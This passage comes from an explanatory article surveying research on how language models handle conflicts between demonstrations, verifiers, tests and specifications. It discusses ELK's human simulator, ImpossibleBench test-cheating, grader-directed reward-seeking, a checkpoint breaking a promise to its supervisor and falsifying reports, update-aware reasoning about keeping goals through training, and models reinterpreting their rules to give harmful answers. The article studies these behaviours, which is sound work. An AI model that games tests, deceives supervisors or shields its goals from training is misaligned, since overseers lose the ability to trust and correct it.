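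Many other policies fit the 980 prompts. A model might follow the verifier on arithmetic and the demonstrator on wording, and there are about a million ways to divide 20 conflicts between two sources. Random testing does little to narrow these down. A sample of 50 prompts would miss all 20 conflicts about 35% of the time, and it would miss the 8 that separate copying the demonstrator from giving right answers about 66% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to look for conflicts and find out the right answers to them. The evaluator must also keep some conflicts out of training, because a model can memorise which source to follow on a prompt it has already seen.

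### Reporting the truth or predicting a belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave an early statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part predicts what a camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening in the room. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence.

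Training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator turns the predictor's own information about the room into answers, while a human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If every label is correct, the two give the same answers in training and so have the same loss. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

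A single wrong label favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. The simulator corresponds to the policy in the table above that copies the demonstrator. Correcting the 8 wrong demonstrations would remove the advantage that SFT gives to copying, but would only produce a tie. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter training would produce. They consider it plausible that direct translation is the more natural solution, since the predictor already has to represent what is going on. But they want a training method that works in the worst case, so the possibility of a human simulator is enough to count against a method. Their argument is a reason to doubt that training is guaranteed to produce a direct translator, but it isn't an estimate of how often real models would end up as simulators.

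A model that has learned to reproduce someone's wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations. The probes usually recovered the correct answer regardless of the model's output, especially in the middle layers. However, the name in the prompt marked exactly when these models should err, and ordinary training data seldom mark a supervisor's mistakes so clearly.

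### Learning which sources to believe

A model can also learn to rely on one source more than another without being told to. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with invented names in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about these people, such as what xyz did, and on definitions of who xyz was. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, A or B. Definitions tagged A always fitted the answers, while those tagged B never did.

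In a second stage, the model saw only definitions of new strings. A third carried tag A, a third tag B, and a third a tag the model had not seen before. When the researchers then asked about the new strings, the model answered better if the definition had carried tag A than if it had carried tag B. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this distinction, and the training loss was about the same for every kind of definition, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag.

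The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it depended on how well the tag predicted reliability. If definitions with tag A were right only half the time, the tags made no difference. If they were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with tag A more than true definitions with tag B. A source's mistakes can therefore influence a model more when the source is usually reliable.

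When asked directly who a string referred to, models did even better if its definition had carried the unfamiliar tag than if it had carried tag A. The models may have learned to discount tag B more than to trust tag A, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the result, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages. The main effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened with larger batches, which fits one proposed explanation, that small-batch training tends to align the updates from related texts. But larger batches also made the models worse overall, so the cause remains uncertain.

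In related work that the paper cites, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that putting a fixed string in front of useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. In their experiments, usefulness depended on how often the training data covered a subject, and no source contradicted another.

In both experiments, models treated a source as more reliable when it helped predict other training data. This is a limitation when that data contains a verifier's mistakes. If a model learned about demonstrators in the same way, it would treat a demonstrator as slightly less reliable for answering the 12 disputed prompts correctly. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the lower estimate of reliability would carry over to prompts where the verifier has no verdict.

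### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured whether trained models follow a written specification or a test suite when the two disagree. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a test might require a function that identifies prime numbers to reject 7. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the suite requires two different results for the same input. The models were told to put the specification first, so any model that passed the tests had disobeyed its instructions.

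GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files, and the model had tools for them, whereas each LiveCodeBench task involves a single function. A single figure for how much a model defers to tests would therefore be misleading.

The one-off results could have a fairly innocent explanation. In real projects a test is often more exact than the description, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that check for details the description leaves out. A model with experience of such tasks could reasonably guess that the description is out of date. This explanation fits the conflicting tasks less well, because no sensible requirement would demand two different results for one input. It also doesn't explain why a model would disregard an explicit instruction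 about which source takes priority.

The pass rate also measures ability. A model that tries to satisfy an impossible test and fails gets the same score as one that refuses to try. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally had higher rates, which may be partly due to ability. Ability can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7.

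### Beliefs about the grader

A model might follow a test because it treats the test as a description of the task, or because it expects the test to decide its reward. Researchers can distinguish these reasons by changing what the model believes about its reward and checking whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, uses this method and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

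They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If f is the style and R is how often the model uses it, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't),

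where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to mention both authorities, because in early trials that described only one, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a model may recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

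Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained to favour the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to favour users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to the original model's leaning and to weak training, but the result makes small gaps in the grader's favour hard to interpret.

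They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

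The most striking result concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise under each set of beliefs. The last column is calculated from the two percentages.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
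|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions, whether or not the grader favoured honesty. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, which is close to how it would behave if it already assumed that only completion counted. A second task, about falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern. These results come from unreleased checkpoints with implanted beliefs, and safety training might change the results. They are still better evidence about motives than a transcript, because the two copies of the checkpoint differ only in the documents they read.

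Training on reward hacking strengthened the tendency. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The models were rewarded for succeeding on hackable tasks, but they also became more sensitive to a grader's harmless style preferences.

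A model's beliefs about the grader can also be wrong. OpenAI describes a model that correctly recognises a safety evaluation but wrongly concludes that it should obey every instruction, when the evaluation is meant to reward refusing dangerous ones. Such a model acts on its own guess about the evaluation rather than on what its developer wants or what the evaluation actually rewards.

### How deference to a checker can spread

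Reinforcement learning could produce reward-seeking without anyone intending it, because training makes traits that tend to accompany reward more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In the equation's basic form, a trait spreads in proportion to the covariance between having the trait and succeeding. In a simple simulation with GRPO, traits that correlated with reward became more common, traits that correlated negatively with it became rarer, and traits that no response displayed could not change in frequency.

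In the example with 1,000 prompts, suppose the trait is siding with the verifier, and half of the model's responses to each conflict have it. With rewards of 1 and 0, the covariance is 0.25 on each of the 20 conflicts. It is zero on the other 980 prompts, because the demonstrations and the verifier agree there. The average over all prompts is 0.005, so the pressure is weak. But it has the same direction in every conflict, and nothing in reinforcement learning opposes it. If only 1% of the responses sided with the verifier, the average would be about 0.0002, and the habit would take much longer to form.

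Training can also reinforce traits that don't cause the reward. If responses that speculate about the grader also happen to be more careful, rewarding the care can make the speculation more common too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would help distinguish a model that benefits from thinking about its grader from one that does so only because the habit accompanied other, rewarded behavior.

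Højmark and colleagues cite November 2025 Anthropic research by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. One interpretation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

The effect isn't always large. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, in coding environments that rewarded hacking. Its hacking rate on the LiveCodeBench version of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. In a separate test of harmful actions by AI agents, it did only slightly worse than before, and severe, general misalignment stayed near zero. The two groups used different models and training, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they show that rewarding shortcuts doesn't always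 corrupt a model's wider behaviour. Some side effects may not come from the shortcuts, since one of Khursheed et al.'s models lied more on factual questions after reward-hacking training, but also after training on ordinary bug fixes.

### When a model reasons about its own training

A model that reasons about its grader may also reason about how a reward will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed, while reading transcripts from standard evaluations, that the model sometimes considered that training might reinforce its present actions and make similar ones more likely in future models. It did so without prompting, in settings with no mention of training. They call this update-aware reasoning.

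In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it took to be its developers' own. It reasoned, for instance, that a misaligned action now could make such actions more common later, which is a reason to behave well. Højmark and Newman are concerned because the same reasoning would let a model with bad goals keep those goals by behaving well during training. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. The transcripts show that the model can reason this way unprompted, but not where the reasoning came from or whether the model would have acted differently without it.

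Motives would be just as hard to infer in an open conflict between sources. For example, a model in training might believe one answer is right, know that the verifier accepts only a different one, and give the answer the verifier accepts.

Several motives would produce this choice. The model may be acting to get the reward, or it may expect that a penalty for its honest answer would make it less honest in future. It may also have concluded that an answer key is more often right than its own calculation, which is sensible if keys are usually good. Its written reasoning may not reveal the motive because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, such reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to the final action. An experiment could do so by changing the model's belief about whether its answer will be used for training and checking whether the answer changes.

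According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which the model never mentioned a grader. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had some effect on what it did. That effect was not necessarily harmful, since paying attention to how a task will be judged can also mean reading the requirements carefully.

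### Telling the model which source to follow

One remedy is to label where each training signal comes from, so the model can learn to treat sources differently. The experiments with tags suggest that models will use such labels, but will apply them to everything from a source. Labeling a demonstrator as reliable would therefore increase the influence of the demonstrator's 8 mistakes as well as the 992 right answers. The developer also has to base the label on something better than agreement with the verifier, such as an independent audit, because otherwise the label would pass on the verifier's mistakes.

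A label may also limit where a lesson applies. Højmark and colleagues left out a tag that researchers often place in front of synthetic documents, because models partly learn to use the new knowledge only when the tag is present. They wanted the knowledge to be available everywhere, but a developer might want to confine a lesson to labeled cases. If a note such as "graded by exact match" came with the strict "1/3" checker, the model might learn to reduce fractions where the note appears and still leave 12/36 unreduced for a user who asks for it. None of these experiments tested labels on a verifier this way.

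Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to the training instructions. The developer tells the model during training that a shortcut is permitted. Taking the shortcut then follows the instructions, so rewarding it no longer trains the model to ignore what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, among others, as evidence that this partly reduces the spread of misaligned behaviour, but they report that it can still generalise badly. Khursheed and colleagues cite a less encouraging result, in which training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to hack. An instruction attached to the rewarded task may work better than such documents, but these separate studies did not compare the two directly.

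Instructions can also settle a conflict when the model is in use. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both had cheating rates above 85% under a loose instruction. When Zhong and colleagues told the models to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

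Letting the models end the task by flagging the problem for a person worked better there. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, this option lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. It also slightly reduced performance on the original tasks. Hiding the tests reduced the rates to nearly zero, but it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Flagging is the only one of these remedies that brings a conflict to someone's attention. If a model flagged exactly the 20 conflicts in 1,000 prompts, a person would have to review only 2% of the prompts.

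The most general remedy is a written specification of how the model should behave. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a model trained to follow one would keep doing so when a reward contradicted it. They wrote a short constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, and trained gpt-oss-20b to follow it in three stages. They trained the model first on documents about the rules, then to imitate answers that followed them, and finally with rewards from a judge that checked for compliance. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking a rule.

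In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests written in a particular style. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests in that style.

| Training before the opposing reward | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | About the same as with the constitution |
| Constitution | 60% | About the same as without it |
| Constitution, with compliance still rewarded on other prompts | – | 65% |

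The constitution slowed the change but didn't prevent it. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the delay didn't depend on that rule. Putting the constitution back into the instructions after training did not restore the earlier refusals. The models seem to have retained their rules, but training on the reward had led them to interpret those rules narrowly. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the model that had never learned the constitution.

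Explaining the rules made little difference. Khursheed and colleagues compared a constitution that gave no reasons for its rules, one that said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one that derived them from a broader value. The trained models broke the rules at similar rates and with similar excuses. Li and colleagues had earlier found that explanations make models less likely to reinterpret their rules, but they did not then reward the models for reinterpreting them. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

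After reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking in code, the models with a constitution still hacked about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. In the coding tasks, they learned to hack despite the constitution. About a quarter of each training step went to conversations in which a judge rewarded following the rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations. The models learned to follow that rule in conversation, but this did not lower the rate of hacking in code. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewarding compliance inside the coding environments might work better.
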